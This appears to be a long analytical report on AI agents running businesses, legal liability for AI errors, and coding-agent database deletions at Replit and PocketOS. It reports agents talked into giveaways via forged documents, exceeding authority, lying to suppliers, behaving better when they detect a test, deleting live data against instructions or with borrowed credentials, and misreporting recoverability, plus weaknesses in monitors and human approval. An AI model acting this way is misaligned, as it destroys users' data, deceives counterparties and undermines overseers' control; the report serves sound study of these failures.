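| Location | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York, London |
| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a supervising agent and a merchandise agent |
| Purchases | From Andon Labs, acting as wholesaler | A person checked before each purchase |
| Prices | Claudius alone | Claudius, after required research, with a supervising agent |
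| Result | Loss | Weeks at a loss became rare |

Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory that always showed the purchase price of each item. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would see each purchase first. Purchases therefore needed prior approval, while most selling stayed within the agent's own scope of authority.

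By late August, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in total sales. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. Anthropic's December charts show that the business stabilised and then improved, but the company says the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

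Anthropic says required procedures were among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying, instead of promising something cheap and fast. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but were more realistic. Anthropic also credits the research tools that made these checks possible, and better prompts, which reduced unwise discounts. The merchandise agent, Clothius, made a decent profit on many of its products. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a clearly separate job. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

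These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them. Anthropic introduced the newer models alongside the new tools and procedures and didn't test each change separately. Customers' behavior also changed, as Anthropic says its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

### One agent supervising another

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, had the title of chief executive. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. In one message, it wrote that every financial decision needed its approval and that every price should leave a margin of at least 50%. In the same message, it wrote that the shop needed another $12,287.25 to reach a $15,000 revenue target. The correct figure was $12,350.80, since revenue so far was $2,649.20.

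After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic counts both as revenue given up entirely. Much of the generosity had apparently shifted from discounts and giveaways to refunds and credits. The business began to make money during this period, but Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of Seymour.

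Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. A second copy of the model might catch most errors in a random sample and still miss the ones that matter, because a request that persuades the first copy is likely to persuade the second. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", in increasingly ecstatic language.

A supervising agent can also exaggerate a small problem. At one of Andon Labs' deployments, customers wanted refunds, which staff had to process by hand and were slow to handle. The chief executive agent described a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filled its records with pointless notes and tasks.

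Andon Labs also uses AI models purely as monitors, with no sales targets. Some read short stretches of the agents' messages as they appear and report obvious misconduct. Another model later examines longer stretches of the history. The live monitors often can't tell whether an agent's statement is true, because they see too little of what came before. For example, a monitor that doesn't know who works at the shop might believe an agent that refers to a made-up pricing department.

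### Mistakes that survived the changes

The second-phase agents were much better with customers who dealt in good faith, but they remained easy to mislead. A product engineer proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. The contract was worth only $260, so a cap on spending would not have stopped it.

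When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, after a vote meant only to choose a name for the supervising agent. Anthropic's staff had to restore Seymour to the job. The onion contract came partly from missing legal knowledge, but the other two mistakes seem to reflect poor judgement about what Claudius was entitled to decide.

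Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both setups. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). One reporter produced forged board papers that suspended the supervisor's power to approve decisions. A supervising agent offers little protection if a customer can remove its authority with a document that nobody checks.

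### Small losses add up

Most of these mistakes cost little individually. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3. A 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents. If 99% of customers get the discount, the shop gives up about $740 over a thousand sales, nearly three-quarters of its profit, even though each discount costs it only 75 cents. Reviewing every sale, at the earlier figure of $2 per review, would cost $2,000. It makes more sense to look at the week's margin, find the discount and change the rule.

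That works only if somebody learns from the errors. Claudius didn't learn reliably, as its return to discount codes shows. People did most of the learning, and they rewrote its instructions, put purchase costs on its screen and made it do research before quoting prices. An office shop is a good place for this because, unlike with a deleted database, a bad week costs little and the agent can try again the next week.

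Customers also learned from dealing with the agent. People who discover that an agent will grant discounts come back for more and tell their colleagues, so its mistakes do not turn up at random. The error rate that matters is the one after customers have found the agent's weak spots, and measuring ordinary sales during a quiet trial period may not reveal it.

A small shop can still run up large losses. An agent can give away only the goods in stock, but it can promise any amount. During the happy hour, a customer got the agent to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then to take the $1,000 out of that credit. The agent estimated that filling the happy hour orders would have cost about $493,000 and brought in $40. After someone questioned whether the offer made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. As with the procurement agent's forty orders,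 the agent needs a limit on its total commitments as well as on each transaction.

### What simulated shops add

Before the office shop opened, Andon Labs had tested AI models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. The Decoder reported that every model had runs that went off course, and that the models rarely recovered. In one run, a Claude agent wrongly concluded that it had to close the business and tried to contact an FBI office that didn't exist.

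*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine business, and the score is the money in its account at the end. The simulation includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, all drawn from experience with real machines. In the latest scores, Gemini 4 Carbon finished with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini's result.

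The cost of running the agent can change how models rank. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put the AI fees for a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428. After fees, their earnings are within about $400 of each other. Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

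A high balance doesn't mean that the agent dealt fairly with customers and suppliers. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been billed for. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refunds and wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, never lied, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score. Claudius gave too much away to customers in the office, whereas several models treat customers and suppliers badly in the simulation, where the instructions say that only the final bank balance counts. Better profits might partly come from shifting costs onto other people, so a company would have to monitor refunds and complaints as well as its margin.

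Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元 reported that Fable 5.2 recalled reading the benchmark's paper and treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps. It placed only small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs said this caution explained only part of its low score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment on a different task. Adding one line to say that the environment measured agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. A simulated score could therefore understate or overstate how well a model would do in real trade, and the model might treat real suppliers worse than simulated ones.

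### Is an office shop a fair test?

An office shop is an unusually easy business in several ways. Its customers work a few steps away, Andon Labs does the physical work, and Anthropic can absorb the losses. Success there would be little evidence that an agent could run a supermarket. Anthropic argues that the shop is a good preliminary test because it is fairly simple, and that failure would suggest AI isn't ready to manage companies. This is a reasonable defence of the first phase, which failed, but a weaker defence of the second, which partly succeeded.

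The customers, however, were harder to deal with than most. Anthropic admits that its employees weren't typical, since they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. The visit to the *Journal* was a test among people Anthropic didn't control. Andon Labs reports several attempts a day to fool the agents at each of its sites. It accepts that this makes the setting less realistic but thinks the safety testing is worth it.

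By June 2026, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, was saying he didn't think humans could run the office machine much better. He gave no financial accounts to support this, and his company builds such systems. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, doing better than Claudius had with the board papers. But it lost track of simultaneous orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It also ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time.

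Petersson agrees that simpler businesses suit the agents better, and Andon Labs' first ventures with the public have gone worse than the office machines. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the café spent over $16,000 and took in $5,700 within about a month. Some of the spending was on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs said Mona forgot earlier orders once they left its context window, much the same weakness that Claudius's notes were supposed to address. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café was still not making a profit in November. Most days it had fewer than ten sales, and on many of those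 days the AI fees matched or exceeded the takings.

Poor sales don't prove that the agent is to blame, since many cafés run by people also fail. Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, is even harder to judge. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing the company. A shop that brings its owner publicity can lose money for a long time before the owner needs to fix it.

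The shop's agent, Luna, also manages people, but Andon Labs keeps more control over this work. It employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of a policy it had written and forgotten. Luna could only recommend the dismissal. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

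## Air Canada and Workday: who answers for a company's AI

Members of the public have more reason to sue over a bad price or a false promise than the customers of Anthropic's office shop did. Courts have begun to decide who pays when a company's AI gets something wrong.

### A chatbot's mistake about a fare

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled on a dispute over a few hundred dollars in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

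Moffatt booked two flights at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced rate on November 17. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

The airline argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so it made no difference whether wrong information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. The argument would probably have failed for a human employee too, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

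Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The airline's best argument was that the reliance was unreasonable, because one click would have revealed the correct rule. But it couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other.

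The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Its own figures for the fares and taxes add up to C$670.88, because two of its sums are each out by C$10 in the airline's favour.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended the case badly. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, and it offered no information about how the chatbot worked. Since the claim depends on carelessness, a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better.

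### When the software makes the deal

Air Canada's system was a chatbot, not an agent. It told Moffatt to fill in a form, and the airline's staff decided the claim. An agent with access to the payment system could have granted the refund immediately. Moffatt would then have had the money, and the airline would have needed a legal reason to get it back. With an agent that could change the terms of the ticket, the dispute would have been about a contract, and a customer who sues on a contract doesn't usually have to prove carelessness.

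Contract law has addressed automated transactions for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an *electronic agent* as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Canadian provinces, including British Columbia, have similar statutes. A company therefore can't escape a contract merely because no employee saw it. The definition doesn't depend on how the program chooses its response, so it seems to cover AI agents as well as simple ordering systems.

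These statutes leave open what happens when the software agrees to something absurd. Courts can undo some contracts made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. Since no person had made the trades, the court asked what the programmer had known when writing the trading software.

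That approach suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody writes an AI agent's replies in advance, so it is less clear whose knowledge would count if two agents agreed to an absurd deal. The case of the customer who talked Andon Labs' agent into selling a Cybertruck for $1 is easier, because a person making such a deal plainly knows something has gone wrong.

A limit on an agent's authority may protect a company less than it expects. Suppose an airline instructs its agent to refund no more than C$200, but the agent promises C$600 to a passenger who can't see that instruction. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a human agent's act binds the principal if the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had the power to act. A court could reach a similar result for software by treating its messages as the company's own,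 as Rivers did. A cap in the payment system would block the C$600 refund but wouldn't prevent the agent from promising it.

Some companies accept such losses without a dispute. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a business owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

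Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than software companies do. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Persons include companies and other bodies that can hold rights and obligations, but not computer programs, which the commentary calls "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

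In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) calls this the apparent consensus, but points out that the commentary is limited to the present and cites only one article in support. Some scholars argue that a program should count as an agent if its principal uses it as one.

A human agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions, pass on important facts, and act loyally, which rules out competing with the principal or using its confidential information. An agent who breaks these duties may have to pay damages. An AI agent can't owe such duties and can't be sued, so a customer has to sue the company that used it. That company may then have a claim against the vendor.

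Companies can face more liability when the law treats AI as a tool than when it treats AI as a legal agent. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who notes that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If the law recognised AI agents as legal agents, a company could argue that its agent had exceeded its authority, which is similar to what Air Canada tried to argue.

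### Agency law or software controls

Even if AI agents have no legal duties, the duties of human agents might still be a good guide to what companies should require of AI agents. Kolt thinks agency law identifies the right problems. For example, a user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform without saying which platform to use, what the agent may sell or how it may advertise. A human agent must work out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask. Delegation is another problem, because a human agent usually needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, but some AI agents can create others to help them.

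Kolt is less confident that the usual remedies will work. Bonuses and penalties have little effect on software, and they address poor motivation, while an AI agent often fails because it isn't competent. Kolt's example is a customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation, much as Air Canada's chatbot did. Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work faster than people can follow. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents' work more visible, divides liability among the people who design, operate and use them, and makes agents respect interests beyond their users' own.

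Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, are more optimistic. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for ways to prevent them in software. They are confident largely because of application programming interfaces, or APIs, the defined channels through which one program sends requests to another. An airline's booking system, for example, can reject an agent's request for any fare the airline doesn't offer. They also rely on value alignment, the training that steers a model away from harmful outputs. They admit that this training doesn't yet cover loyalty and conflicts of interest, but say it should. They also want agents to explain themselves before and after acting, so that users can step in.

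The two accounts agree on a good deal, including that loyalty has to be part of an agent's design, and disagree mainly about how much existing controls can do. Desai and Riedl are right that an interface is a strong barrier against a forbidden action. It can't manage a person's incentives, but it doesn't need to. But it would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from writing a false sentence. It also helps little when each action is permitted but the pattern of actions causes harm, as can happen when software screens job applicants. Kolt's argument is therefore stronger for the cases discussed here.

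### Workday: screening by a vendor's system

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onward and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

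Mobley's main claim is *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. He doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Workday replied that the law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the claim to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The three federal laws Mobley relies on define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a business can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates.

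The legal agent in this theory is Workday, which allegedly uses its software to do the employers' work. The ruling doesn't make an AI system a legal agent, and it doesn't make every software vendor liable. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part in that choice by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

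Lin was also worried about a gap in the law. At the hearing she described a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor was liable as their agent, it seemed nobody would be. Employers could then avoid responsibility by handing hiring to someone else's AI.

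Lin dismissed some of the claims. She ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it screened candidates but didn't find them, and that Mobley hadn't shown that Workday intended to discriminate. At this stage Lin had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true, so she made no finding about what the software had done.

Control is the difficult part of the theory. A legal agent acts under the principal's control, but an employer can't inspect the rules a vendor's model applies. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that having the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. This is plausible, but customers have similar rights in many service contracts, so the right to control does little to distinguish agents from other suppliers. Lin's spreadsheet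 example distinguishes them better, because it focuses on how much of the decision the software makes.

### Where the Workday case stands

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that this was a preliminary step with a low legal standard. By then the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had withdrawn its guidance on AI hiring, and a presidential order had told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang argues that the agency theory survives these changes because it rests on the wording of the statutes and ordinary agency law.

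Workday has since lost two more rulings. In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to continue, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under that law, Workday is directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. In July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, Law360 reported.

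On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective. Workday also says that applicants to the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature describe the same results, rejection or silence, as applicants to nearly 500 employers that hadn't.

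That comparison would weaken the case if it held up, but it relies on what individual applicants remember. Rejection rates by age at the two groups of employers would be much better evidence. Workday says that the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. No court has found that the software discriminated. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

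Workday also says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. But if recruiters open only the applications that the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected the rest. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the recruiters would then have formal authority while the software had real authority.

### European limits on automated decisions

A European court has already dealt with this argument in a case about credit. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human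 intervention and contest the decision. This is less than the review of every action that Darapaneni and colleagues describe, because a company relying on these exceptions has to provide a human only when someone asks.

In the *SCHUFA* case, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to. Lin worried about a similar gap in Workday's case, and both courts responded by looking at who had actually made the decision.

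Article 22 might therefore still apply to an employer whose recruiter clicks "reject" on every low-ranked application. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employer could support its case by showing how often its recruiters depart from the ranking, and why.

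Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Employers and other users have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require anyone to approve each decision in advance, and someone who can stop the system can still miss a biased pattern in thousands of rankings.

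Software that filters job applications is high-risk under the Act, as are most systems that score people's credit. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. Until December 2027, Article 22 remains the main European limit on using software to reject applicants.

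### What liability leaves open

So far, the AI itself has not been held liable. Air Canada had to compensate its passenger. An employer can face claims over its hiring even if Workday is also liable, and their contract may then divide the cost between them. It is less clear who is liable when people use a developer's AI directly, without another business involved. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI raises that question for legal help.

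A company still has to decide whether to delegate the task, and the damages it expects to pay can be a poor guide. Suppose every passenger a chatbot misleads could win C$812, but only one in 50 makes a claim. The airline would then expect to pay about C$16 per wrong answer, and the other 49 passengers would bear their own losses.

Money also remedies some mistakes better than others. An airline can refund a fare, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked them last, and would struggle to prove that they would otherwise have got the job. An employer that expects few successful claims could still have good reason to make a person read the applications. For some acts, the law doesn't let people skip human review just because they are willing to pay for the errors. For instance, a lawyer who files a document in court owes the court a personal duty, and a payment from a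 software vendor doesn't discharge it.

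## The Replit database deletion: coding agents and the limits of human approval

Software developers were the first people to use AI agents on a large scale. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, either on the developer's own computer or on the servers that run the finished product. Most of its mistakes are easy to undo because developers keep earlier versions of their code. But a command can delete stored data in seconds, and sometimes the data cannot be recovered.

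### Nine days on Replit

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, used it to build an app in July 2025. He had been working on the app for nine days when the agent deleted its live database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

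Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent also had an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", SFist (2025) reported. But these were only sentences in a conversation, and Replit's software didn't enforce them. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the platform used one database for both testing and the live app. When some of the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on the live records.

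According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote afterwards, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." It wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried anyway and got the data back.

SaaStr describes the agent's false statements as lying and an attempt at concealment. A simpler explanation for the false claim about recovery is that the agent lacked information, since SaaStr also says it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent's confession that it "panicked" is no more reliable. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that an agent's account of its own reasons is often incomplete or wrong, so the confession may explain nothing about what happened inside the model.

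The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup, largely because Replit had backups all along and Lemkin had believed the agent when it said the data could not be recovered. That is a fair description of the damage, but a customer who believed the agent and started again from scratch would have lost the data needlessly.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days:

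- The platform would create separate databases for development and for the live app.
- Users would find it easier to restore an earlier state of a project.
- A planning mode would let users talk to the agent without letting it change anything.
- The agent would be able to read Replit's own documentation, including the part about recovery.

Replit first released the separate databases as a test version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit now tells users that once they publish an app, further development doesn't directly modify its live data. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the loss entirely, but doubted that a planning mode was a real code freeze.

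### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar deletion happened nine months later, with a different agent and hosting company. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

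The agent tried to fix a problem with a login credential by deleting a storage volume and recreating it. It searched the company's files and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one delete command to Railway, the hosting company. The volume contained the live database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the deletion took nine seconds.

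PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The Daily WTF quotes Crane saying that Railway never warned PocketOS the token could also delete data. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletion commands sent by programs took effect at once. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said the company had recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to those commands. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported.

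Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). An earlier incident, in which a person made the mistake, supports him. On April 13, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume, which held live data, and asked for help in the company's forum. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the delete command was immediate and permanent. At PocketOS, however, the agent also contributed to the deletion by using a credential nobody had given it for the task, without asking first.

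### Which protections would have worked

Engineers had standard defences against accidental deletion long before AI agents existed. The first is to separate test systems from live ones, so that a mistake during testing destroys only test data. Replit's single database lacked this protection. PocketOS did have a test environment, but the token gave the agent access to the live system. Separation therefore works only if the agent has no credentials for the live system and can't find any.

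Under minimum access rights, each person or program gets only the permissions its job requires, so an agent can't exceed them whatever command it issues. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have rejected the delete command. If Replit's agent had been able to read the live database but not change it, it could not have deleted the data after its queries came back empty.

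Backups make a deletion reversible, except for changes made since the last copy. They have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, which PocketOS failed to do. Somebody also has to know that they exist and have tested them. A delay before deletion gives people time to cancel it, and protects customers who have never thought about backups. Neither measure helps if the agent emails a customer or publishes a password, since those can't be undone.

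The last protection is to require approval before a destructive command runs. Lemkin had asked the agent to get approval first, but it went ahead without it. Software has to enforce the rule, and a person has to give the approval. If a hosting company's system only shows an "are you sure?" prompt, an agent can confirm the command itself.

| Protection | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
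| Separate test and live systems | Absent; would have prevented the loss | Present, but the token got around it |
| Minimum access rights | Absent; would have prevented the loss | Absent; would have prevented the loss |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Present, though the agent denied it | Absent; the hosting company recovered the data |
| Enforced prior approval | Absent; would have depended on Lemkin | Absent; would have depended on PocketOS's staff |

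Human approval is the only protection that depends on a person making the right choice at the time, and it is the one users of coding agents encounter most often.

### How developers supervise their agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

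Many users choose not to be asked for approval. Anthropic found that 62% had either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. About half of active users of the command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program, and the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

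Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's February study measures interruptions by turn, the period from when Claude starts work until it stops. People who had used Claude Code for around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also turn on full automatic approval more often, so Anthropic concludes that they have switched from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

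The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The data can't show which interpretation is right, because they record how often people interrupted but not whether they did so at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply a correction or missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People watching an agent also need time to react. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

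The decisions that people leave to the agent are often ones that can destroy data. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run, and this category would include deleting a storage volume to fix a login problem.

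In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative and the habits were self-reported, though respondents had little obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness. A reviewer who reads only the finished code may never learn that the agent deleted something while writing it.

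Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

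### An experiment with dangerous commands

To test how well people catch a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm.

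The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check that most Claude Code plans now use by default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The drop from 17% to 5% fits *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to requests the more of them they see. It could also partly reflect who was still answering requests late in a session. But fatigue can't explain why testers missed five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Automation bias is a likely cause, since people tend to assume there is a good reason for a command if a competent system proposes it. Breaks and fewer requests should help with fatigue, but people can still trust the agent too much even when they are well rested.

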